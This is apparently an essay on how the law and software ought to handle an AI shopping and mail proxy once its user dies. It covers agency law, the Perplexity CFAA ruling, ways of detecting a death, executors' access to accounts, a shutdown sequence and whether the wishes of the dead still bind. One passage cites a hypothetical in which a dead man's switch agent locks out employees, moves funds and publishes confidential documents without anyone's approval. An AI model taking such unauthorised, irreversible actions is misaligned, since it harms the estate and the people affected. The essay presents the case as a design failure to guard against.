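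Public.Law's *Probate Code section 4304* shows that California also protects an agent who acts under a power of attorney in good faith and without actual knowledge of the death. Montana's statute comes from the same source as California's, but its rule is slightly different. According to the Montana Legislature's *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest* (2023), the agency ends only for people who have notice, so it can be over for Paul while an airline without notice may still rely on it.

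The older rule protects heirs, who didn't choose the agent and can't supervise him. But under that rule, a cautious seller would have to confirm before every sale that the principal was still alive. The newer rules move most of the risk of an unnoticed death to the estate, which makes sense if relatives usually hear of the death first and can warn others. This argument is somewhat weaker for AI proxies, because a proxy could make hundreds of purchases before the news reached it, while Paul might make two or three.

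### Powers that survive death

Danforth and the California statute both make an exception for a "power coupled with an interest", which the current Restatement treats as a power given as security. Suppose Marta borrows $3,000 from a neighbour and gives him the power to sell her piano if she doesn't repay it. He holds this power for his own benefit, so unless they agree otherwise, she can't revoke it, and it lasts until the debt is repaid, even if she loses capacity or dies. In Britain, the *Powers of Attorney Act 1971* similarly restricts revocation of a power that secures a debt or property interest.

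An ordinary proxy has no such power, because it acts for Marta's benefit and has no claim on her property. Its provider might have such a power if she had given the provider security for unpaid fees. That could let the provider collect the fees, but it wouldn't let the proxy book flights for her. The provider also couldn't make the proxy's general authority permanent just by calling it irrevocable.

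German law has the opposite default. Under section 672 of the Civil Code, translated in LawEuro's *Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*, an agreement to carry out someone's business survives that person's death or incapacity in case of doubt. Section 675 extends this rule to paid contracts for managing someone's affairs. Under section 168, in LawEuro's *Agency and authority*, the agent's authority to represent the principal generally lasts as long as the underlying agreement.

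If Marta had lived in Germany, Paul could therefore often have continued to act after her death. German Probate Lawyer's *Mandates in German Civil Law and their use in international Estate Planning* explains that his declarations would bind her heir until the heir revoked his power. Paul could then act for the estate while the probate court determines who inherits, but he could also spend the estate's money before the heir knows about him.

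Because the rule applies only "in case of doubt", a court might decide that an agreement to book Marta's holidays ended when she died, since nobody else could take them. Even then, German law would treat Paul's mandate as continuing for his benefit until he knew, or should have known, that it had ended. If a delay would be dangerous, he would also have to keep acting until the heir could take over, for example by having a plumber fix a burst pipe in Marta's kitchen.

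Marta could avoid the German default by stating that Paul's authority ends at her death. Under the American rules, she would find it harder to extend his authority past her death. The Restatement allows a written instrument to preserve authority through incapacity, but it has no similar provision for death, apart from powers given as security. If she wanted someone to manage her affairs after she died, she would normally need an executor or a trustee.

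### A flight and a subscription

Now suppose the law treats Marta's proxy exactly like Paul. She dies suddenly on day 0. She had asked the proxy to watch for a cheap fare, and on day 2 it finds one and books her a $400 flight. Her executor learns of the death on day 5. On day 6 the proxy renews a $120 magazine subscription. The airline and the publisher have dealt with the proxy before, with Marta's approval, and don't know she is dead.

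The table shows whether each purchase binds her estate. In the last two rows, unlike in the others, the executor reports the death on day 5.

| Purchase and who knows | Older common law | Restatement | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, when nobody involved knows | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Renewal, when only the executor knows | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Renewal, after the executor tells the proxy | No | Probably | Yes | Yes, unless the executor also revokes |
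| Renewal, after the executor tells the publisher | No | No | No | Yes, unless the executor also revokes |

Under the older rule, the estate owes nothing, and the airline and publisher bear the loss. Under the other rules, the estate owes $520 if the executor tells nobody, unless the sellers' terms allow a refund. The German answers for the renewal assume that the agreement with the proxy survived Marta's death. Under German law, the flight binds the estate even if the agreement ended, because neither the proxy nor the airline had reason to know that it had.

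The executor's discovery on day 5 doesn't by itself end the proxy's authority under any of these rules, but it lets her warn the proxy or the publisher. Under the Restatement, telling the proxy ends its actual authority, but if it renews anyway, the publisher can probably rely on its apparent authority, so telling the publisher is safer. In Germany, reporting the death may not be enough, and she should also revoke the authority.

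The executor also risks liability if she stays silent. Under a related rule in the Restatement, someone can be liable if she knows that others mistakenly believe an agent is acting on her account, knows they may rely on that belief, and does not take reasonable steps to correct them. A day's delay after a death seems reasonable, but a month's delay might not if she watched the proxy place new orders throughout.

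If Marta herself accepted automatic renewal when she subscribed, her estate may owe the charge under a contract she made while alive. The publisher then wouldn't need to show that the proxy had authority on day 6.

### Whether the proxy is an agent or a tool

The Restatement defines an agent as a person, so a court couldn't simply apply the table to software. In August 2026, a US appeals court considered who is acting when an AI agent shops for someone. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can use Amazon for Perplexity's customers. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against accessing computers without authorisation.

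Amazon won at first. According to JOLT Digest, the district court in March distinguished the user's consent from Amazon's permission and held that Perplexity lost its right of access when Amazon withdrew that permission. The Ninth Circuit lifted the resulting order on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges thought the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers when the assistant carried out a task. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

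The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. It had limited the holding to "access" under the CFAA on the facts before it, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort. So the ruling doesn't decide whether a proxy's purchase binds its user, let alone a dead user's estate, though it suggests that the purchase is the user's own act.

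On day 2, however, Marta is dead and can't act through a tool. Under the traditional contract rule, an offer lapses when the person who made it dies, so she may have no contract with the airline. California's section 2356 protects people who deal with an agent, so the airline may lose that protection if the proxy is only a tool. The airline could then end up in much the same position as Bridgman, which is the result the newer rules were meant to avoid.

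A court could avoid this by treating the flight as something Marta arranged when she gave the instruction, or by extending the protection for people who deal with agents to people who deal with software. Extending the protection seems fairer to an airline that saw only a valid account and a working card. The Ninth Circuit had no reason to consider the problem, because the Perplexity case did not raise the death of a customer.

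The proxy's provider could also be the legal agent. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that a user might be giving Perplexity a key that the company then uses to enter Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. The court didn't adopt this view of the facts. But in a comment on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman notes that the opinion encourages courts to look closely at what a provider does to help its users. A provider that does enough may become the legally relevant actor, though nobody yet knows how much help that would take.

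*Agents Aren't Agents* rejects the idea that the provider could be the agent and the AI its subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable to the principal and put her interests ahead of the provider's. Software has no assets, and its developers' instructions can override the user's. On this view, if anyone is the user's legal agent, it must be the provider, which would take full responsibility for what the AI does. The paper also gives an example with no agency relationship, in which software updates a person's blog under their name. Marta's proxy resembles this when it answers her letters.

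### Whose knowledge counts as notice

Suppose a neighbour emails condolences to Marta's shared family account on day 1, and the proxy files the message. Nobody tells the provider about Marta's death until day 7. Under the Restatement, the proxy's actual authority ends on day 1 if the proxy's notice counts, or on day 7 if only the provider's does.

- If the message in the proxy's files counts as notice, neither purchase has actual authority.
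- If the executor's knowledge counts, the flight has actual authority but the renewal does not.
- If only notice to the provider's staff counts, both purchases have actual authority.

Counting what is in the proxy's files as its knowledge is closest to the human rule, since Paul would have read the message and stopped booking flights. But a proxy can fail to draw the obvious conclusion from a message in its files, as the tests of stale preferences showed. The rule might also give companies a reason to build proxies that don't look for bad news.

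The executor's knowledge fits least well, because section 3.07 concerns notice to the agent and to the person the agent deals with. Her role is closer to the principal's, since she now manages the estate that has to pay. Under German law, too, the agent's knowledge generally counts rather than the principal's when knowledge affects the validity of a transaction, but that rule doesn't help much if the only candidate for the agent is a tool.

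Notice to the provider is probably the most workable test, because a company is a legal person and an executor can prove when she wrote to it. But it is hard to decide what the company has reason to know. If everything on its servers counts, the company has notice as soon as a condolence email arrives, even though no employee has read it and most customers wouldn't want one to. Counting only formal reports would let a company ignore strong evidence of a death until someone filled in the right form.

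During the Perplexity hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent. EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, reports that the court found the question irrelevant because the assistant was a tool. A court deciding a case like Marta's would find it harder to avoid asking whether an AI agent ever has knowledge, because under both the Restatement and the California statute the result depends on what someone knew.

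A provider could settle part of this in its terms of service by giving an address for reports of death and saying how quickly it will act on them. Those terms wouldn't bind the airline, which never agreed to them. *Agents Aren't Agents* also warns that providers often use their terms to limit liability and narrow customers' remedies. A fair clause would have to let an executor stop the proxy quickly, as well as protect the company from late reports.

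Under the Michigan Legislature's *MCL 35 501*, a military report listing someone as "missing" does not count as notice of death and does not end an agent's authority under a power of attorney. By analogy, a week without a reply from Marta shouldn't end the proxy's authority as her death would, although it may be a good reason for the proxy to pause.

### Using agency law to design a proxy

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) combines agency law with the economic theory of delegation. Both concern agents who know more than their principals, can use their own judgement, may be disloyal and may pass work to others. Kolt considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a shopping platform within a few months. Agency law helps identify what the user has left unsettled, such as which methods the agent may use, when it should ask for consent and whether it may hire other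 agents.

Kolt is less confident that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. The principal's death makes this worse, because she can no longer monitor anything. The proxy also lacks one of Paul's reasons to be careful, which is personal liability. Under German law, if he made a contract without authority and the estate refused to approve it, he could have to perform it or pay damages. If he hadn't known that his authority had ended, he would owe only the losses the airline suffered by relying on that authority. A proxy has no money to pay either amount.

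In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue against applying agency law directly to AI agents, which are still software. They would instead use it to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet. They expect existing engineering to help, since APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange requests, can restrict what an agent can do. A provider that can switch off a proxy's access to payments doesn't have to deter it from spending after notice of a death.

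This answer is convincing for revocation, where Marta's instruction to stop can trigger the switch, but it is less complete for death, because the legal rules disagree about what the specification should contain. Under the older rule, the provider would try to reverse the flight booking, while under the Restatement the booking would stand. Under German law, the proxy might keep running until the heir intervened. A designer could reasonably stop all new purchases on notice and leave earlier ones to the courts, but agency law doesn't require exactly that design.

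Desai and Riedl also find that computer scientists have largely left out the duties of loyalty that human agents owe, and they would have developers include these duties when aligning AI agents. They recommend explanations before an action, so that users can prevent a mistake, and after a mistake, so that users can correct it. Kolt thinks new technical and legal infrastructure is necessary, particularly to make agents' activities visible and to assign liability. Marta's case partly supports Kolt. Nobody would read an explanation sent to her inbox before the renewal on day 6, so her executor would need the same controls, and the provider would need a reliable way to confirm that she was the executor.

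## How software learns of a death and what it should do then

Nothing inside Marta's proxy changes when she dies. Its access tokens stay valid until they expire or someone revokes them, and her card works until the bank learns of her death. The weekly grocery order she set up keeps repeating. If the proxy treated her silence as consent while she was alive, it will continue to do so.

If Marta dies, approval steps stop only the tasks that need a new answer from her. A request to book a flight would go unanswered, but she approved the monthly donation long ago, and the proxy doesn't ask about it each time. To stop donating, the proxy needs other evidence that she has died.

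### How a proxy could find out

The simplest evidence of a death is inactivity. Google lets users decide in advance what should happen to their data if they stop using their accounts. According to Google's *About Inactive Account Manager*, the company looks at recent sign-ins, recorded activity, use of Gmail and check-ins from Android phones. The user sets a waiting period of 3 to 18 months, according to the Digital Death Directory's page *Google*. *What Happens After You've Set Up Google Inactive Account Manager* describes Zeltser's trial of the feature with a test account. Google sent warnings by email and text message a month before the deadline and repeated them three times. After the deadline, it waited two more days before notifying the trusted contacts.

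A proxy could defeat this system by accident. It signs in to Marta's account and opens her mail, and if Google counts that as her activity, she will seem alive for as long as the proxy runs. It might also file the warnings with her routine mail. An inactivity test should therefore ignore everything the proxy does. Even then, the test is slow, and it can't tell a death from a long illness or a switch to another email provider.

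A regular check-in is quicker. Suppose Marta taps a button every Sunday. She has a 2% chance of dying in a given year, or about 0.04% in a given week, and while alive she forgets 2% of her check-ins. If she misses one, the chance that she is dead is only about 2%. If she misses two in a row, the chance rises to about half, if forgetting one week doesn't make her more likely to forget the next. But a lost phone or a hospital stay would make her miss several in a row, so the true figure is lower.

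A relative can report the death within hours, but can also lie. The password manager LastPass lets users name a contact who may request access to their stored passwords if they die or lose capacity. According to Digitpatrox's *Fake LastPass death claims used to breach password vaults*, the owner receives an email about the request, and the contact gets access automatically when a waiting period ends. A contact who wanted Marta's passwords could make the request while she was in hospital and unable to object.

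Criminals have also exploited people's fear of such requests. In October 2025, LastPass (2025) warned customers about fake emails with the subject line "Legacy Request Opened (URGENT IF YOU ARE NOT DECEASED)". The emails claimed that a relative had uploaded the customer's death certificate. A proxy that handles Marta's mail has to reject such fakes without discarding a real request.

A death certificate is better evidence than a relative's word, but companies find certificates hard to check. Dean Saxe, who works on digital identity standards, explains in Help Net Security's *Life, death, and online identity* that proof of death differs between jurisdictions, so a global company needs a separate process for each. A certificate also doesn't show which accounts the dead person owned or whether the sender has any authority over them.

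Official registers would spare companies some of this work, and they are usually right about the deaths they list. The US Social Security Administration recorded 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and determined that 12,504 of those records, or 0.22%, were wrong, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026). At that rate, about 22 of every 10,000 customers a proxy provider found on the list would be alive. The real number could be higher, because the count includes only errors the agency has found.

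Some errors come from mistyped numbers and others from false reports by relatives, banks or other government agencies. Auditors who reviewed 175 corrected cases from earlier years found that staff had not properly documented the correction in 78 of them, which makes the causes harder to identify. WSOC TV's *Woman loses benefits after Social Security mistakenly declares her dead* (2026) reports that an Atlanta woman recovering from heart failure lost benefits and incurred tens of thousands of dollars in medical bills after such an error.

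Death registers also omit some deaths. In October, the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026) announced that the agency had added 17 million missing dates of death. Access to the records is limited too. GAO's *Social Security Death Data* (2026) explains that even the Treasury's system for preventing improper payments used a version without state death records until a pilot programme gave it temporary access to the full file. A company that runs proxies might have to rely on the less complete version.

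Officials can also falsify a register deliberately. Axios' *Social Security is now an immigration enforcement tool* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the Social Security Administration moved the names of more than 6,300 living immigrants into its death file. By July it had changed their listing to "unverified", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. A proxy that deleted its records because of such a listing could have destroyed documents its principal needed to prove she was alive.

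### The OpenID Foundation's white paper

Saxe also co-edited *The Unfinished Digital Estate* (Flanagan, Kiser and Saxe, 2026), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for digital identity. It concludes that no widely adopted framework connects a person's death or incapacity with someone else's permission to manage her accounts. Companies have no standard way to ask whether a user has died, or to withdraw a report that turns out to be false. Marta's will may name someone to look after her accounts, but a company that can't verify the appointment may do nothing or delete everything.

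The white paper discusses MOSIP, a platform governments can use to build national identity systems. MOSIP can notify banks and other approved organisations of a registered death, and it allows the notice to be reversed. It leaves the transfer of accounts to the companies and the people users nominate. Flanagan and colleagues point out that fraud would remain a problem even with a good register, since people fake deaths, fail to report them, or manipulate the process as nominees.

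They propose a "digital estate service" that would stand between users and companies. It would confirm the death, check the identity of the person Marta had chosen, and give that person credentials that other companies recognise. Each company would still decide what those credentials allow. Companies wouldn't each have to examine death certificates, but a single false confirmation could open many accounts at once. Saxe also told Help Net Security that he doesn't see a clear incentive for companies to take part.

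Much of the white paper concerns the difference between impersonating someone and acting on her behalf. If Marta's brother signs in with her password, he can do anything she could, and the company's logs record his actions as hers. Giving him his own credential lets the company see who acted and limit or withdraw his access. Apple already gives a chosen contact a separate credential for some of a dead user's data, though not for stored passwords. Flanagan and colleagues recommend phasing out impersonation, partly because it has led to social media posts from dead people's accounts, including one from a congressman's account that promoted a candidate for his old seat.

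The white paper names several standards and drafts that could support limited, revocable access:

- OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, published as RFC 8693, lets software trade one access token for another with different permissions. The new token can record who is acting and for whom.
- User-Managed Access, from the Kantara Initiative, supports several delegates at once, each with a limited scope and period.
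- Sovrin's guardianship credentials record who is the guardian and who is the dependant, under which legal system, and allow others to audit or revoke the arrangement.
- The Delegated Authority Specification, which an OpenID working group is still developing, covers AI agents as well as humans.

These tools describe permissions, but they don't establish that someone has died or determine what should happen next. Token exchange could even make things worse if a proxy used it to trade Marta's old token for a fresh one after her death. The provider should cancel the old tokens and issue separate ones to the executor.

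The white paper's discussion of AI focuses on recreations of dead people and whether those people consented. Apart from the working group's draft, it contains little about ordinary agents that keep working because nobody has told them to stop.

### Who gets access under US law

American law gives executors some access to a dead person's accounts through the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015), a model that states can adopt. A sponsor's summary of the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act clarifying the rights of fiduciaries to access digital assets* counts only four US jurisdictions that have no such law. The act also covers trustees, agents under a power of attorney and court-appointed conservators. It sets an order of priority for deciding who may see what:

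1. The user's choice in the company's own online tool comes first, as long as she could change that choice at any time.
2. If she made no such choice, her will, trust, power of attorney or other record decides.
3. If she left no instructions at all, the terms of service apply, and the act's default rules cover anything the terms leave out.

Google's Inactive Account Manager comes first in this order. Suppose Marta named a friend there in 2019, fell out with him, and then made a will giving her executor access to everything. Google would still follow the 2019 choice, even though the will is newer. Flanagan and colleagues warn that the law has no settled way to cancel such a choice after an event like divorce, though it often has one for traditional beneficiaries.

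The tool can notify up to ten people and give each of them different data. If Marta has also chosen to have the account deleted, those people have three months to download their share before the deletion (Google, 2021). If she chose the shortest waiting period and then had a stroke, she could lose her account about six months later while still alive. If she never sets up a plan, Google may delete the account after two years of inactivity.

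Many people leave their accounts under the terms of service, the last in the order, without knowing it. Peacock's *When the Dead Text Back* notes that most Americans die without a will, so the terms control unless they have used an online tool. Bennett and Bennett's *Big Tech is Becoming the Executor of the Dead* (2026) argues that companies therefore keep most of the power. Microsoft used to release a dead customer's data to relatives who showed a death certificate, but now it will consider doing so only with a subpoena or court order. In a New York case, a surviving spouse got access to the contacts and calendar in a Google account but not to the email.

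Part of that caution comes from the law. Under the act, an executor can normally get a list of whom Marta wrote to and when, but can read the messages only if Marta consented or a court orders it. A proxy that has read all of Marta's mail may therefore reveal what the act keeps private if it summarizes the mail for the executor.

A running proxy could also obstruct Marta's executor. The act lets a company refuse an executor's request if it knows of lawful access to the account after the request arrived. This protects a living user whom someone has reported dead, but a company might mistake the proxy's access for Marta's. The act was written before such proxies existed and doesn't settle whether their access counts.

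Even for a successful request, the model text suggests giving the company up to 60 days to respond, long enough for the proxy to place eight weekly grocery orders. Access to Marta's records also doesn't give the executor power over Marta's money, which has to come from probate law. The executor may not use that access to impersonate Marta, so she couldn't have the proxy keep answering letters as if Marta were alive.

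### A shutdown sequence

The proxy should stop well before the executor has finished the paperwork. A reasonable sequence would be:

1. Pause new commitments. The proxy stops buying, booking and writing in Marta's name, and the provider suspends its access to her card.
2. Preserve the records. The proxy saves a dated copy of its preference model, permissions and recent actions, and lists unfinished tasks with their deadlines. It stops updating the preference model.
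3. Notify a person Marta named in advance. The message should come from the provider and state only what it knows. Google's sample notice does this well, since it tells contacts that the user has stopped using his account and doesn't claim that he has died.
4. Hand control to whoever has legal authority, usually the executor. The provider checks the death certificate and her appointment, cancels Marta's tokens and gives the executor her own. She may not be the person whom the provider notified.
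5. Complete only what the executor approves. She might have the proxy request a refund for a flight, for example.
6. Archive or delete. The executor may need the records for taxes or disputes, so deletion should wait until she has settled the estate.

The harder a step would be for Marta to undo if she turned out to be alive, the more evidence the proxy should need before taking it. Two missed check-ins and an unanswered phone call are enough for it to pause and message her brother, but nowhere near enough for it to give someone her letters. Deletion needs the most evidence and the longest delay, because mistakes in official registers can take time to be noticed. If Marta returns, she should be able to restart everything by proving her identity in a way the proxy can't imitate, such as a video call with the provider.

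The table applies this to Marta's four tasks.

| Task | She isn't responding | Someone credible reports her death | The executor has control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | Send basic food once more and ask her brother to visit | Cancel all orders | Close the account and claim refunds |
| Routine mail | Stop replying and keep what arrives | List bills and deadlines | Send notices she approves, in her own name |
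| Monthly donation | Hold the payment | Hold the payment | Pay or cancel as she decides |
| Medical record | Give doctors what Marta agreed to share | Pass on any organ donation wish at once | Keep it private, then archive or delete it |

The groceries are an exception to the immediate pause because Marta may be ill in bed and need them. One unnecessary delivery costs little, and bags still on the doorstep the next day would be useful evidence too. Once someone credible reports her death, there is no reason to send more.

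The proxy shouldn't wait for a death certificate before passing on Marta's organ donation wish, since surgeons may have only hours to act. The proxy makes no commitment by telling the hospital, so a general pause shouldn't stop it from doing so. But Marta has to authorise this while she is alive, and the proxy has to confirm that it is dealing with the hospital. The rest of her medical record can stay closed.

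The donation is simpler. If the proxy holds a $20 payment by mistake, it can send the money later, but if it pays after Marta's death, the executor may have to ask the charity for a refund. How much weight the executor should give to Marta's wish to support the charity is a separate question.

*WAKE*, an independently proposed protocol, has a similar structure. The agent first tries to reach its owner and her emergency contacts, and then a person she chose confirms the death. The agent pauses optional tasks, sends messages she prepared, and keeps critical tasks running for a grace period. Finally, it archives its memory, keeps only selected knowledge from it, or deletes it, as she instructed.

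The human check is a good safeguard, and a grace period could prevent Marta's home insurance from lapsing before anyone notices. But *WAKE* puts the owner's instructions above everything else, even if her beneficiaries disagree. A proxy following those instructions could spend the estate's money without legal authority if it kept paying bills, or destroy records the executor needs if it deleted itself. It would be safer for the proxy to warn the executor about the insurance deadline and let her approve the payment.

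### When silence should trigger an action

The original dead man's switch stops a train or a machine when its operator lets go of a handle. The shutdown sequence is similar because the proxy does less when its principal goes silent. Software sold as a dead man's switch usually does more when its user goes silent. Alcazarsec's *Google Inactive Account Manager* describes a product that sends messages and files the user has prepared after the user misses check-ins. Y.O.D.O.'s *Google Inactive Account Manager* describes a competing service that also requires someone to verify the death before it releases any messages.

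*Dead Man's Switch Autonomous Agents* describes how a more powerful version could go wrong. In its example, a company founder tells her agent to act if she gives no sign of life for seven days. She dies, and a week later the agent locks employees out of the company's systems, moves company funds into a frozen account and publishes confidential documents, all without any living person's approval. The paper proposes that a living person, such as an executor or a company officer, should have to sign off on each action, and that the agent should otherwise go into a safe state.

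The case for that rule is even stronger if the founder is alive. Based on the figures for Marta's weekly check-in, the person is still alive in about 98 of every 100 missed check-ins. The agent would then have wrecked the company over a minor problem, such as a lost phone.

Still, some actions are worth taking on silence alone. If Marta misses a check-in, a message asking her neighbour to knock on the door could save her life, and it does almost no harm if she just forgot. She could also have the proxy tell her brother where to find her will. In both cases she has chosen the specific action, she can cancel it beforehand, and a false alarm does little harm. None of this is true of a proxy that moves her savings because it predicts she would have wanted that.

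A switch is harder to judge when its owner expects someone to silence her. A journalist who fears arrest may want her documents published if she disappears, and waiting for a death certificate would defeat the purpose. Requiring one named person's approval might defeat it too, since the police could also arrest that person. But automatic publication could expose her sources when she is only somewhere without a signal. She could instead have the switch send the documents to two lawyers in different countries, either of whom could decide to publish.

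## Whether the wishes of the dead still bind

An executor generally can't give away an estate's money just because the dead person would have liked it. If Marta wants her monthly donation to continue after her death, she has to provide for it. Suppose her will leaves $4,800 in trust, enough to send $20 a month to an animal sanctuary for 20 years. Her brother is the trustee, and the proxy prepares each payment for him to approve.

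Three years after Marta's funeral, $4,080 remains in the trust and her brother is behind on his rent. The law forbids him to take the money, but he can ask what justifies that law. The next payment won't please Marta and stopping it won't hurt her, but her brother is alive and needs the money.

### The Epicurean argument

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is not bad for the person who dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) fills in steps that he left unstated. Adapted to a donation that her brother cancels, the argument goes:

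1. Only pleasant experiences are good for Marta in themselves, and only painful ones are bad for her in themselves.
2. The cancellation isn't an experience, so it isn't bad for her in itself.
3. Anything else can be bad for her only by causing her bad experiences.
4. Marta no longer exists, so the cancellation can't cause her any experiences.
5. Whatever is bad for her must be bad either in itself or through what it causes.
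6. The cancellation is therefore not bad for her.

The third step is too strong, because something can also be bad for a person by preventing good experiences, as when a sedative makes her sleep through a party. Many philosophers answer Epicurus this way, holding that Marta's death was bad for her if it deprived her of years she would have enjoyed. But this doesn't show that cancelling the donation is bad for her, since a payment three years after her funeral would have given her no pleasure. Heathwood (2026) points out in *Posthumous Harm* that someone can consistently believe that death harms people and that nothing afterwards does. To show that the cancellation is bad for Marta, one has to reject the first step.

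### How a later event could harm her

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, rejects the view that only experiences can be bad for a person. He describes a man whose friends betray and ridicule him without his ever learning of it. Nagel thinks this view gets the explanation backwards, because people are unhappy to discover a betrayal because betrayal is bad. He applies the same reasoning to the dead and concludes that breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead man.

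But the betrayed man is alive while his friends laugh at him, and Marta is dead. A defender of posthumous interests, those that events after a person's death can serve or set back, has to say who is harmed and when. The philosopher George Pitcher's 1984 answer would make the victim Marta as she was when alive, when she cared about the sanctuary. According to Hauskeller (2017), Pitcher counted an event as a misfortune for someone if it goes against one of her more important desires or interests.

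This seems to require an event to affect the past. Pitcher replied that later events often make earlier descriptions true without causing anything. Franchitti's *I Owe It to Her* quotes the example of Ronald Reagan, who would have been the penultimate US president even during his own term if his successor had turned out to be the last. Similarly, if Marta's brother cancels the donation, it becomes true that her wish was going to fail when she signed her will.

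Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, first held that a person's interests survive her death and that later events harm the interests themselves. He abandoned this view in 1984 because it treated each interest as "a little person in its own right", and adopted one like Pitcher's.

Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* objects that, under Pitcher's definition, no one could grade students fairly or end a relationship without harming someone. A defender of the definition can accept this, since a fair grade may harm a student without wronging him. But then harm to Marta gives her brother a reason to keep paying that his need for the money might outweigh.

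### Partridge's and Taylor's objections

Ernest Partridge argued that no event after a person's death can alter a moment of her life. On his view, frustrating a desire harms someone only if she still has the desire at the time, and Marta's desires ended when she died. Partridge still thought the living could wrong the dead, but James Stacey Taylor denies that the dead can be either harmed or wronged.

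In *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics* (reviewed in Olick 2013), Taylor accepts that proof found after a man's death can show that he was a murderer. But he argues that being worse off is a different kind of property, because it requires something to have affected the man's life. Heathwood replies that if having a desire that will go unfulfilled is bad for a person, then whatever thwarts it also makes it true that her life contained that harm. This is a good reply to the worry about changing the past, but it won't persuade Taylor, who accepts the first step of the Epicurean argument, that only pleasure and pain affect how well a life goes.

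Heathwood describes a harder problem from Richard Brandt. A six-year-old wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. At 50 he no longer wants to, and it seems absurd to say staying home harms him. If proxies should ignore preferences that living people have dropped, it is unclear why they should act on preferences that ended when a person died.

Parfit replies that only some desires are conditional on our continuing to have them. Marta wanted piano lessons only for as long as she wanted to play, but she wanted the animals fed whether or not she was there to care. This helps with the donation, but not with a boy who insists that he wants the ride even if he later loses interest. Another possible reply is that the boy changed his mind, while Marta died without changing hers. Heathwood answers that the old wish would seem just as irrelevant if a blow to the head had removed it.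 The problem remains partly unsolved, although the man of 50 has a present wish to stay at home, while Marta has no present wish that conflicts with her will.

The distinction is still useful to a designer. A preference model shows that Marta likes donating, but it may not show whether she wants the donations to continue after she dies. The proxy should ask her while it can.

How closely the wish is connected with Marta's life also matters. Parfit imagines hoping that a sick stranger will recover. If the stranger recovers years later, without Parfit's knowledge, it is implausible that Parfit's own life has gone better. A passing remark that Marta was fond of donkeys would be much like that hope. Her trust is different because she acted to bring about the result, which made it one of her aims.

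### Duties to the living

Even if nothing can harm Marta now, her brother may have reasons to keep paying. Partridge based the duty to honor the wishes of the dead on what living people need from one another. People want to provide for causes and children they won't live to see, and they can do so only if others carry out their arrangements. Alfred Nobel might never have funded his prizes if he had expected his heirs to set his will aside. Marta's brother benefits from this practice too, and he may have a will of his own.

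This argument explains why wills need legal protection, but it fits a secret breach less well. If he stopped the payments and nobody noticed, no one would trust wills any less. Yet most people would still think he had let Marta down. The argument applies better to the company that runs her proxy, because it sets one policy for all its customers, and they would have reason to worry if that policy were to ignore their instructions after they died.

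Lawyers face a similar problem in explaining duties owed to an estate. McBride (2020) writes in *Legal Obligations to the Dead* that it is generally accepted that these duties can't rest on interests the dead person has now. He argues that the most popular attempt to base them on interests the person had while alive justifies much less than people suppose.

All sides leave some room for carrying out Marta's instruction. According to Olick, even Taylor would have hospitals record people's wishes about organ donation and intend to follow them unless there were good reasons not to. The views differ more over what counts as a good reason to override a wish. Olick doubts that a refusal to donate would ever prevail under Taylor's view when the organs could save lives. Nagel and Pitcher can give the refusal more weight, though neither has to treat it as absolute.

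### When the sanctuary closes, merges or changes its aims

A lot can happen to a small charity in 20 years. The table distinguishes between carrying out Marta's instruction, applying it to events she didn't foresee, and making a new choice on her behalf. Assume she once wrote that she hated seeing animals in cages.

| What happens | Carrying out her instruction | Applying it to the new facts | Making a new choice for her |
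|---|---|---|---|
| The sanctuary closes | Impossible, so payments stop | Pay the farm that took in its animals | Pick whichever charity the model predicts she would like best |
| It merges with a zoo | Pay the merged charity if the will covers successors | Ask whether her dislike of cages rules out this zoo | Decide that she would have come round to zoos by now |
| It stops keeping animals and campaigns against meat | Keep paying the same charity | Ask whether she was supporting the animals or the wider cause | Switch to a climate charity because people like her now prefer one |

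Literal obedience works badly in the third case. The account number still works, so the proxy could keep preparing payments without anyone noticing that the animals had gone. Marta gave up meat for the sake of animals, which suggests she might have liked the campaign but doesn't show that she wanted to fund it instead of animal care. Her brother should look at what she wrote when she chose the sanctuary, which the proxy can find for him.

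The climate charity is different because Marta had no desire about it. On Pitcher's account, a later event can harm her only by frustrating a desire she actually had, so not paying the charity doesn't harm her, even if the model correctly predicts that she would have come to want it. The argument from the interests of the living doesn't support the switch either, because wanting others to respect your instructions doesn't amount to asking a machine to invent new ones.

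There is no sharp line between applying an instruction and making a new choice. Paying the farm that took in the sanctuary's donkeys is close to what she asked for, while paying a donkey charity abroad is further from it. One practical test is whether her brother could defend the payment by pointing to something she said or did, without relying on the model's prediction. If he couldn't, he is probably making a new choice.

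Marta could have left written instructions for the proxy to find a suitable charity if the sanctuary closed. The proxy would then be following her instructions when it chose one. Her brother should still approve the choice, because a trustee, unlike the proxy, can be held responsible for a bad decision.

### How the law limits control by the dead

The law enforces only some of the wishes of the dead. *Is it moral to respect the wishes of the dead above the living* (Blog of the APA, 2017) gives the example of someone who wants their spouse never to remarry. The state won't enforce that wish, even if the spouse promised to respect it. People who run businesses don't feel obliged to follow the preferences of dead founders. But people have wide control over what happens to their wealth after they die, and the amount involved is probably in the trillions.

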